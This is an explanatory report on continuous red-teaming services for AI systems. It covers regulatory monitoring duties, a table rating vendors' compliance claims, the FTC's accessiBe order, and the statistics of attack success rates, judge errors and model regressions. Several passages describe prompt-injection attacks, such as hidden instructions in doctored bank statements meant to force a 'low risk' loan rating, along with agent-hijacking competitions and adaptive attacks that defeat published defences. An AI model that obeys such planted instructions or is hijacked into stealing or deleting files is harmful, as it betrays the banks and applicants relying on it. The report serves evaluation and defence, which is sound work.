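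The FDA is also looking for better information about devices already in use. In September 2025, it asked for comments on how to measure their performance, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports a new FDA contract for a system to track AI devices after deployment. Yesil counts more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and says regulators have no central way to track their performance.

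Public documents don't fill that gap. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 9.0% of the approvals, or about 62, contained a prospective study for surveillance after sale, and 46.1% gave detailed performance results. The review focused on transparency, safety reporting and the patients in the studies, so it has no comparable figure for security tests. Makers may also monitor devices without publishing the results, and a penetration test report can be too sensitive to release in full. A hospital that wants to know whether anyone has attacked a product will usually have to ask the maker.

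### Surveillance in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires every manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system. Manufacturers must actively collect data on a device throughout its life, use the data to update the risk assessment, and correct problems. For higher-risk devices, they must also write a periodic safety update report, at least yearly for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. The scan software would probably need a yearly report because a missed brain bleed can kill.

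The regulation also requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, but it doesn't say how often to test that security. A yearly report could cover complaints, incidents and accuracy without including any attempt to deceive the model. The Cyber Resilience Act requires regular testing, but it excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation. The FDA's non-binding recommendation is more specific about testing frequency than EU device law is.

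The AI Act lets device makers build its monitoring duties into their existing surveillance system if the result protects people equally well. The scan software's maker could keep one plan and add the results from the altered scans as evidence that the software resists attack. The maker would not have to report every incident twice, because the AI Act limits its own reporting duty for medical devices to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker would report other serious incidents under the device rules.

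The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the main high-risk duties for devices to August 2028. The Commission will limit some of the Act's duties where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, but it still has to specify which ones. The case for limiting duplicate paperwork is strong, but the case for limiting the Act's cybersecurity article is weaker because that article lists attacks on AI that the device regulation never mentions.

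In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's annex where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. Any equivalent requirements would then have to come from later device legislation, so a maker preparing for 2028 should check the proposal's status before designing its monitoring around the AI Act.

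## What do sellers of continuous red teaming offer, and are their legal claims correct?

Bank and device regulators rarely specify which attacks a company should try on its AI systems, and many sellers now offer to choose them. Their software attacks an AI system automatically, on a schedule or after each change, and links the results to laws and standards. The testing can be useful, but some sellers cite rules that have changed or overstate what the law requires. A report that cites an article of the AI Act doesn't show that the product complies with it.

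### How a typical product works

The buyer starts by connecting the product to the system it will attack. *The 10 Best AI Red Teaming Platforms for Enterprise AI Security* (Pignati, 2026), written for NeuralTrust, compares ten products and ranks NeuralTrust's own, TrustTest, first. TrustTest needs only an endpoint (the address at which a system accepts requests), not access to the model's internals. The maker of the loan assistant would probably connect a test copy, so that invented applicants don't end up in a bank's records. The connection limits what the product can find. For example, if it can only send chat messages, it can't test how the assistant handles an uploaded bank statement that has been doctored.

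The product then draws on a library of attacks. AccuKnox's *Find AI Vulnerabilities Before Attackers Do* advertises more than 1,500 probes in four categories: prompt injection, hallucination, toxic output and unsafe code. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming* (2025) advertises over 500 attack vectors covering more than 50 techniques. Each seller decides what counts as one attack, so these numbers don't show which library is better. Palo Alto Networks describes an attack as a technique combined with an objective, such as using white text to obtain a "low risk" rating. Counted that way, 50 techniques and 10 objectives would make 500 attacks.

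Stored attacks become less useful as developers fix the weaknesses they expose, so many products also generate new attacks. For example, a language model might translate a hidden instruction into Portuguese or split it across two documents. Palo Alto Networks uses an AI agent that studies the target and then devises attacks to suit it. The company argues, sensibly, that asking for bomb-making instructions is a poor test of an agent that handles refunds. Its example of a suitable attack on an application that summarises financial statements is an attempt to extract data from the underlying databases.

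Next, software has to determine whether each attack worked. AccuKnox lists several detectors, including Google's Perspective API, which scores how abusive a text is, and a model that detects contradictions. Neither is an obvious way to spot an unjustified "low risk" rating in a polite and consistent summary. The maker would need its own check, such as code that compares the rating for a doctored statement with the rating for the original. TrustTest records each test as passed, failed, blocked, error or not executed. The last two results matter because an attack that never reached the assistant doesn't show that its defences work.

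AccuKnox calls its testing "always-on" and says it schedules tests with cron, a program that starts jobs at set times, so the attacks run as often as the buyer schedules them. Palo Alto Networks' product can also run from the build pipeline, the automated steps between a code change and a release. Pipeline runs could cover all 12 of the loan assistant's yearly releases, while a nightly schedule might catch an unannounced update by the model's supplier. Neither approach helps much against a newly published technique until the library includes it or the generator happens to produce it. According to Pignati, Mindgard's product fetches the latest attack techniques at each run.

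Finally, the product generates a report. AccuKnox's report includes the exact prompt, the reply, the goal of the attack and the detector's verdict, so an engineer can repeat the attack and check the verdict by hand. The report also lists the laws and standards the seller thinks each finding relates to.

### What a mapping to the law does

A mapping is a table that the seller prepares in advance. It might, for example, list prompt injection under Article 15 of the AI Act and MEASURE 2.7 of NIST's framework. When an attack using a doctored statement succeeds against the assistant, the software attaches both labels to the result. SPLX's *AI Governance & Compliance* lists a dozen documents that its product covers, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, DORA and HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

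Some of these labels take little judgement to apply because they name kinds of attack or weakness. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of ten common weaknesses in applications built on language models, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques. A prompt injection result can simply be filed under "prompt injection". Whether a result shows a breach of a statute, however, depends on what the product is for, who provides it and what other safeguards it has.

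Suppose the loan assistant resists 480 of 500 attacks and the dashboard displays "Article 15: 96%". The Act contains no such pass mark. A chatbot that recommends films could get the same label and score, although Article 15 wouldn't apply to it. The score doesn't show whether the maker set its threshold before the test, as Article 9 requires, or whether the assistant rates honest applicants accurately.

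The 20 successful attacks don't prove a breach either, because Article 15 allows for measures to detect and contain attacks, not only to prevent them. If all 20 changed only a draft, and ordinary code then recalculated the rating from figures a loan officer had checked, the maker could argue its protection was appropriate. Zscaler's *AI Governance and Compliance*, a brochure for the product that Zscaler acquired with SPLX, therefore goes too far in promising to show "exactly where your AI apps fail to meet compliance".

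The brochure also offers buyers "full control over what 'compliance' means within your AI deployments". That is reasonable for a company's internal rules. For example, a bank may decide that a single leaked record blocks a release. But the authorities, and ultimately the courts, decide what compliance with the AI Act means.

The labels are still useful as an index. If a scan produces 600 findings, a compliance officer can use the labels to quickly find the ones that belong in the Article 15 file, and then judge what they mean for the product.

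### Six sellers' claims

The table below checks claims by six sellers, counting SPLX and Zscaler as one. It adds three pages to those already described. Airia's *AI Red Teaming and Compliance* (2026) discusses EU and US rules. Openlayer, whose product mainly reruns tests on live data, published the guide *EU AI Act post-market monitoring requirements* (2026). ActiveFence's *Deploy AI with confidence. Prove compliance. Protect your brand* advertises attack testing and guardrails, which are filters that block harmful inputs or outputs during use.

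This sample was hand-picked, so it shows what kinds of errors buyers can encounter but not how common they are. The sellers may have corrected their pages since.

| Seller and date of page | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Airia, 2 September 2026 | The AI Act doesn't require red teaming of everyone, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing | Accurate |
| Airia, 2 September 2026 | Red teaming is a "current regulatory expectation" under SR 11-7 | Outdated |
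| Openlayer, 24 April 2026 | Monitoring duties for high-risk systems start in April 2026 | Wrong when published |
| Openlayer, 24 April 2026 | The Commission will publish a monitoring template by 2 February 2026 | Outdated |
| Openlayer, 24 April 2026 | Providers may have to report near-misses within 15 days | Overstated |
| AccuKnox, undated, online in June 2026 | The AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO 42001 "require documented adversarial testing evidence" | Overstated |
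| AccuKnox, undated, online in June 2026 | Fines reach €30 million or 6% of global revenue | Outdated |
| AccuKnox, undated, online in June 2026 | Its evidence is "courtroom-ready" | Too vague to test |
| Zscaler, copyright 2025 | Its product shows exactly where applications fail to comply | Overstated |
| SPLX, undated | Its product maps test results to AI frameworks | Accurate |
| ActiveFence, undated | Customers start with "built-in compliance" | Too vague to test |
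| Palo Alto Networks, 5 November 2025 | Its simulated attacks map to OWASP's list and NIST's framework | Accurate |

Airia opens with a more careful account of the AI Act than most other sellers give. It acknowledges that the rules for high-risk systems never use the phrase "adversarial red teaming", and argues only that they create "a natural path toward adversarial approaches". However, it cites Article 9 for the robustness requirement, which is in Article 15. The error matters little to the argument, but a company that copied the reference into its technical documentation would have to correct it.

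Airia's account of US banking is much weaker. Airia calls SR 11-7 the clearest regulatory reason for financial firms to do red teaming, and says the guidance "requires" models to be validated against adversarial scenarios. SR 11-7 was never legally binding, and the Federal Reserve had replaced it more than four months before Airia's article appeared. The new guidance excludes generative AI. Airia also advertises that its platform maps results to SR 11-7, so a bank's new test reports could refer to withdrawn guidance.

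Openlayer's start date for the main high-risk duties was never right. In April 2026, they were still due to start on 2 August. Its error about the template comes from the Act's original deadline of 2 February 2026, which had already passed when Openlayer published its guide.

Openlayer gives the main deadlines for incident reports correctly, but it wrongly counts near-misses that could plausibly have caused death or serious harm as reportable. Article 73 covers only incidents that have led to such harm, so a weakness that a tester finds before it causes harm is not reportable.

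Openlayer also writes that monitoring must be continuous and "Not quarterly". Article 72 sets no interval for analysing the data, so a provider whose system handles 50 cases a month might reasonably review them every quarter. Collecting no data between those reviews would be hard to defend. Openlayer's practical argument for automation is stronger, since nobody can read millions of outputs.

AccuKnox uses the same verb for three different kinds of document, but only the AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing, and only from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. ActiveFence similarly writes that the AI Act, the ISO standard and the code of practice "all demand proof" of safe and auditable operations, but the standard and the code bind only companies that adopt them.

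The fines on AccuKnox's page come from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. The adopted Act sets maximum fines at half those figures for breaches of the high-risk duties. Its highest fines, €35 million or 7%, are for banned practices.

Apart from Airia's mix-up of two articles, all the outdated and incorrect legal claims make the law seem stricter or more urgent than it is. This helps the sellers, but it may not be deliberate, because web pages also go out of date when nobody maintains them. Buyers can check most such claims quickly. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) publishes the AI Act with the July amendments marked, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amendments.

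### The sellers' best case

The sellers are right that companies need evidence and have few official methods for producing it. EU lawmakers acknowledged in the Official Journal that the standards were late, as were national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. The European standard on AI cybersecurity is still a draft. A maker that waits for it will have less time to find and fix weaknesses before December 2027.

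Airia's best argument is that testing gives a company records that written policies alone don't. With them, the company can show an auditor which weaknesses it found, what it did about them and whether the same attacks still worked afterwards. This is persuasive because a bank would learn something from a dated report on a known version of a system that it wouldn't learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

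The 2026 amendments also give the sellers an argument that Airia overlooks. The amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban can apply to a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards must follow the state of the art, account for foreseeable attempts at circumvention, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider of an image generator would struggle to show that its safeguards meet this standard without trying to get around them.

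The recitals mention red teaming as a legitimate way to assess whether a system complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material. This passage permits such tests, which might otherwise be illegal, but doesn't require them, and it doesn't concern doctored bank statements. It does show that EU lawmakers regard red teaming as a way to assess compliance with at least one rule that isn't limited to the most capable models.

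### Who owns the testers

Large companies have bought several of the specialist sellers. Zscaler (2025) announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and Pignati reports that Check Point bought Lakera the same year. AccuKnox, which advertises its own independence, says that Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. These buyers sell security products, so a test that finds weaknesses can help them sell products to fix those weaknesses.

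Smaller sellers have the same conflict if they offer both tests and guardrails, as NeuralTrust, AccuKnox and ActiveFence do. Pignati presents the combination as an advantage, because a finding can become a rule that blocks the attack, and a second test can confirm that the rule works. This is convenient, but the seller gains from finding many weaknesses before the buyer purchases the guardrail and few afterwards. If successful attacks fall from 40 to five out of 500, the buyer should ask whether the developers tuned the guardrail on those same 500 attacks. A smaller test by another company would help answer this.

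A different conflict arises when a model's developer owns the tester. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build Promptfoo's tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. It said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust those tools. If the loan assistant runs on an OpenAI model and its maker tests it with Promptfoo, OpenAI would own both the model and the testing tool. A bank might then wonder whether the tool would expose weaknesses in OpenAI's model as readily as those in a rival's.

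The announcement contains no evidence that this has happened, and OpenAI says it will keep developing the open-source version, whose code outsiders can inspect. The EU's DORA lets a bank use its own employees as testers if they are independent enough, so a tool's ownership doesn't disqualify the tool. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter about outside evaluators, and OpenAI could hardly count its own subsidiary as one.

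ActiveFence, renamed Alice in 2026, sells tests and guardrails to leading AI laboratories and large companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). Alice (2026) says it works with eight of the ten top laboratories, including Anthropic and Google. This work gives it experience that few competitors have, but because it depends on these laboratories as customers, it also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A bank that hires Alice to test an assistant built on a model from one of these laboratories should ask how much of Alice's revenue comes from that laboratory.

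### The FTC's order against accessiBe

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and can act against sellers that make exaggerated compliance claims. The most relevant precedent involves accessiBe, which sold a website plug-in called accessWidget. The company said the plug-in could use AI to make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. It advertised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year.

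In January 2025, the FTC alleged that accessiBe's plug-in did not make all customers' websites compliant, and that the company's claims were therefore false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The word "unsubstantiated" matters for sellers of AI tests because a company can violate the law by making a claim without adequate evidence, even if nobody has proved the claim false. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had falsely presented articles and reviews as independent opinions. NeuralTrust's ranking of its own product is less troubling in this respect because it appears openly on the company's website.

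The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. Without competent and reliable evidence, the company may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or can ensure "continued automatic compliance with WCAG over time as website content changes". Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The company must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on its claims. The order generally lasts 20 years, and the FTC reported that its three commissioners approved it unanimously.

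The order was a settlement, and accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the main allegations. In *Our response to the FTC settlement*, accessiBe disagrees with them, saying that they rested largely on outdated information and that the FTC never challenged its technology's ability to make websites comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Because no court ruled on the dispute, the order binds only accessiBe and those acting with it, but it shows other sellers what evidence the FTC may expect.

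Sellers of "continuous compliance" in AI make much the same promise, that software will keep a changing product in line with an outside standard. But WCAG consists of fairly specific criteria that people can check on a page, while Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security. This makes a claim of compliance harder both to disprove and to support with evidence. Participants in NIST's workshop complained that trusted methods for monitoring AI were missing, so a seller would have trouble finding tests that the profession generally accepts.

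A narrower claim is much easier to defend. A seller could write that it submitted 2,000 doctored statements to version 4.2 of the loan assistant, that 11 changed a rating, and that it did not test the connection to the customer database. The accessiBe order requires a similar disclosure of limits. Before customers pay, the company must tell them that its product will not correct barriers on third-party web domains that don't use it.

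The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a seller of AI red teaming, but it has challenged other claims about AI. In 2024, it proposed an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC said the order would bar the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service could replace a professional one. A seller that promised to replace a company's auditors or lawyers would be making a similar claim. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service.

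The closest dispute over a compliance product concerns Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for security certificates and reached a valuation of $300 million. The Tech (2026) reported that an anonymous former customer accused Delve of producing fake compliance reports, and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator quietly dropped it. The allegations involve ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and include that Delve sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. They concern the honesty of the evidence, which is more serious than an out-of-date reference to a law.

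IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if such certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability. The maker of the loan assistant would be in a similar position if it promised a bank, based on a dashboard's results, that its product complied with the AI Act. The bank could hold the maker to that promise, and whether the maker could recover anything from the dashboard's seller would depend on their contract.

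## How much does a clean automated test run prove?

An automated service submits 500 doctored bank statements to the loan assistant, and none of them changes a rating. The dashboard shows an attack success rate of 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If it were 0.6%, or about one attempt in 167, all 500 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. This makes 0.6% the "95% upper bound". A higher rate would make 500 failures in a row unlikely, but any lower rate remains plausible. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the bound, so 3,000 failed attempts with no successes would lower it to 0.1%.

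If 0.6% of attempts succeed, a fraudster who tries once will almost certainly fail, but one who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a greater than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a true success rate of about 0.005%, and a tester would need roughly 58,000 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is that low. Few applicants can submit 1,000 loan applications, though a criminal group with stolen identities might, and anyone can send 1,000 messages to a public chatbot.

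Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean run should change a tester's beliefs. After 520 failed attempts, the odds that the true attack success rate is 0.5% rather than 1% improve by a factor of almost 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% improve by a factor of only 1.3. A run of this size is therefore good evidence against common weaknesses but nearly worthless as evidence against rare ones.

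### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Automated tests often don't meet these assumptions. For example, a library of 500 attacks might consist of ten templates with 50 rewordings each. If each template either works or fails regardless of the wording, the run amounts to ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

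The same assumption can exaggerate the danger. An average rate of 0.6% could mean that six doctored statements in 1,000 always work and the rest never do. A fraudster who resubmits one of the rest 1,000 times will fail every time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary between harmful requests, and it treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts at many.

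An experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that held the monitoring workshops, shows how much an attack's chance of success can vary by task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes five malicious tasks that testers tried to make an AI agent carry out. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had a 57% chance, 25 attempts per task would almost certainly have produced at least one success on all five, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. Still, a company that tested each attack once would have underestimated what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly.

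The calculations also assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. Real attackers can break this assumption by studying a failed attempt, changing it and trying again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers did not run out of ideas. The rates overstate the everyday danger, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But even at a 0.5% success rate, a test run of 500 independent attempts would come out clean about 8% of the time.

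### Known attacks and new ones

CAISI also measured how much the choice of attacks matters. Its agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, then developed new attacks for this model. They used some of the agent's tasks to develop the attacks and others to test them, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for, including a bank.

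In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed set of attacks or weak automated ones. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% in the same test environment.

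Those figures don't predict what a loan applicant could achieve. The researchers used plenty of computing power, and in their tests of filters the attacking software could see the filter's confidence score. An applicant would normally see neither the score nor the rating. However, one defence that relied on secrecy still failed 76% of the time against an attack that didn't use any knowledge of how the defence worked. Secrecy would therefore be a weak reason for the assistant's maker to dismiss the results.

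Newer models are much harder to hijack, but the choice of attacks still determines the result. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an automated attacker that OpenAI trained and then used to strengthen its GPT-5.6 model. They tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stored attacks that people wrote for the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues | 0%, after a human check overturned one apparent success |
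| New attacks that GPT-Red devised for the same kind of scenario | Less than 4% |
| Especially strong or unfamiliar attacks held back from training | From 11% to just under half, depending on the set |

A dashboard that used only the stored attacks would show a perfect score. The figure for new attacks is probably higher than it would be in a finished product, because OpenAI tested the model without the surrounding safeguards. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

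### People and automated attackers

In 2025, people were still better attackers than software. On a selection of scenarios and defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part in the wider exercise, so their number may explain some of the human advantage, and a company that hires two testers for a week can't count on the same result.

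By mid-2026, the best automated attacker had outperformed people on at least one measure. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks in the competition's scenarios with new ones written by software against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human attackers when it could not test its attacks first. GPT-Red, which could test and refine its attacks, succeeded considerably more often than the humans did.

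Human testers are still needed. People designed the scenarios, including where the attacker could place text and what the attack should achieve, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. With the loan assistant, software might be better at wording an instruction in a bank statement, while a person might be more likely to notice that the assistant also reads file names.

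The result is also weak evidence about commercial testing services. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it used for the corresponding stage of training its recent production models. A tool trained with less computing power might be no better than the software that lost to people in 2025, so a buyer would need to see it compared with skilled humans on the same system.

### One competition, several success rates

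One set of results can produce very different figures for "attack success rate". *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier and larger competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records.

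About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Participants could try more than once in a session, and the average success rate per session was 12.7%. Every model eventually failed on every kind of misbehaviour that attackers were trying to cause, so the success rate by that measure was 100%. Instructions hidden in outside material, such as a doctored bank statement, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages to the agent.

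The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them again. A single attack was enough to cause between 20% and 60% of the targeted misbehaviours, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all of them in most models. These figures are high partly because every attack in the set had worked before.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates can be compared only if they describe the same thing and each measures it accurately. In one published comparison they cite, one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the other was judged on a single reply. A method that works 1% of the time would score 98% under the first rule.

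The same thing can happen on a dashboard. If an attack on the loan assistant succeeds 1% of the time, and the seller starts counting a success whenever any of ten attempts works, the reported rate rises to almost 10% without any change to the assistant. Switching from ten attempts to one would look like a large improvement.

An average attack success rate can also hide the most serious attacks. In CAISI's tests, the hijacked agent often ran a malicious program but seldom completed an attack that stole files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. Two systems could have the same average even if one often sends a harmless email and the other often hands over its files.

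### When the judge is wrong

The software that decides whether an automated attack succeeded is usually another model, which researchers call a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of its mistakes in a formula:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts as successes × (1 − true rate))

If 4% of attacks succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and counts 1% of failures as successes will give a measured rate of about 4.6%. Replacing it with a judge that catches half of the successes and miscounts no failures will lower the measured rate to 2%, although the assistant is just as vulnerable as before.

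The main danger in a clean run is that the judge missed attacks that succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65%. If a judge that catches only 6% marks all 500 attacks in a run as failures, the upper bound on the true success rate is 10%, rather than the 0.6% it would be if the judge caught every success.

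Judges also raise false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks and found that, on average, they did little better than chance. Another judge had already flagged all of those replies as harmful, so the comparison reveals false alarms much better than it reveals successful attacks that judges miss. False alarms can't produce a clean run, but they can make a system look worse than it is, and correcting them later can make the system seem to have improved.

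Recent models still disagree about which jailbreak attempts succeeded. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five recent models from different companies judge 6,840 apparent successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of them and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Four of the five mostly agreed with one another, but this is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes.

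All three studies concern harmful content, and people can disagree about what counts as harmful. The maker of the loan assistant can test for some attacks more easily, because ordinary code can check whether a rating changed or an email went out. Dziemian and colleagues used such programmed checks in most of their scenarios. The maker would still need a judge, or a person, to decide whether a written summary had become misleading.

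### Reading a falling line

A dashboard might show ten successful attacks in 500 attempts in March and five in 500 in April. The seller could call this a 50% improvement, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. If the cause isn't chance, the assistant may be safer, the attacks may have become outdated, or the seller may have changed how it judges or counts them. The maker can tell these explanations apart only if it has kept the old version of the assistant, the attacks and the replies.

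| Possible cause | What to check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the same test several times on one version | The rate varies as much between identical runs as between the two months |
| A safer assistant | Have skilled testers devise new attacks on each version, with equal time | New attacks also succeed less often on the April version |
| Stale attacks | Compare stored attacks with new ones on the April version | Stored attacks fail, but new ones work about as well as they did in March |
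| A changed judge | Have one judge score the saved replies from both months, and have people check a sample | The fall disappears |
| A changed counting rule | Recalculate both months from individual attempts | The fall disappears |

Products that rely on a fixed library of attacks are at particular risk of running stale ones. If the library was built from attacks that worked on weak models, it may be ineffective against stronger models even when it is new. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL model worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

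Some companies warn readers when their measurements change. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, notes that Google had updated its automated safety evaluations and that the results were not comparable with earlier reports. A dashboard should mark such a change on the graph. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that reconstructing the trend line afterwards may be impossible unless the testers logged their data in great detail.

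### What repeated runs catch

A clean run is much stronger evidence against a large, sudden change. If the loan assistant resisted 500 stored attacks in March and an April update let 1% of such attacks through, the chance of another clean run would be 0.7%, assuming the attacks are independent. If the update let 5% through, the chance would be practically zero. A nightly run could reveal a problem of this size by the next morning.

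Automated testing can take few queries. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated attack tool, reports a median of 24 queries per harmful behaviour tested. At that rate, a check of 50 behaviours would take about 1,200 queries, few enough to repeat at every release. The tool also stores successful attacks for regression tests. Google says in the Gemini report that automated red teaming considerably shortened the time between finding a problem and reducing it.

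Automated tests have measured some regressions. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran the same automated search for harmful replies three times on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. The average success rate rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 did worst in every run, though three runs are too few to rule out chance.

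The Gemma study also shows the limits of replaying old attacks. Attacks that worked on one generation of Gemma worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer that replayed only its Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen most of them fail and might have concluded that the new model was safer, when the fresh search showed it was less safe.

Franco measured a larger regression in more recent models. He ran two kinds of automated jailbreak against Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, making 15,652 attempts on each model. The same panel of judges scored both. The confirmed success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Among attacks that only reworded a request to make it more persuasive, the rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. With this many attempts, chance can't explain the difference.

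Between the two rounds, however, Franco replaced the model that wrote the attacks, so a stronger attacker might explain part of the rise. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much. A company that upgrades its testing tool can avoid this uncertainty by running the old and new tools side by side for one release. The attacks were also designed to elicit harmful content, so they don't show whether Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to obey instructions hidden in a document.

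## Does a continuous red teaming subscription meet these expectations?

A subscription alone doesn't fully meet any of the expectations that apply to the loan assistant. It can supply regular attack results, which several of them call for, but the maker and the banks still have to do the rest.

In an invented example, the maker subscribes in January. Every Monday the service submits 500 doctored bank statements to a test copy of the assistant, and on the first of each month it sends the maker a report on the previous month's runs. The service makes 26,000 attacks a year and tests each monthly release about four times. The subscription is an improvement on hiring human testers only once a year, which would leave 11 of the 12 releases untested.

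The monthly report is a weak point. If a release on 3 March introduces a weakness, the run on 9 March may find it, but the maker won't read about it until 1 April, after the banks have used the release for four weeks. The maker should ask for an immediate alert whenever an attack succeeds.

The table compares the subscription with each expectation. The AI Act's duties for the assistant and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act do not start until December 2027. The NIST and ISO rows matter if the maker has adopted those documents or has promised a customer that it will.

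| Expectation | What the subscription supplies | What is missing | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, monitoring: collect and analyse data throughout the system's life | Weekly results on resistance to the attacks tried | Data from real use, checks on accuracy, a monitoring plan | The maker, with data from the banks |
| AI Act, cybersecurity: appropriate protection against attack | An estimate of how often those attacks work on the copy | The protection itself, a limit set in advance, ways to detect and contain attacks | The maker, with help from the model's supplier |
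| Cyber Resilience Act, if it covers the assistant: effective and regular security tests | A regular schedule and test reports | Tests of the ordinary software, prompt repairs | The maker |
| NIST's AI framework: regular testing and monitoring | Regular, documented attack tests | Monitoring in production, a check on the scoring, an incident plan | The maker, with feedback from the banks |
| ISO/IEC 42001: measure, and verify that risk treatment works | Measurements for one risk | Risk assessment, criteria for acceptable risk, internal audit, management review | The maker's managers and internal auditor |
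| US bank supervision: control the risks of bought tools | A report that the bank can show an examiner | The bank's own judgement of the tool and monitoring of how staff use it | Each bank |
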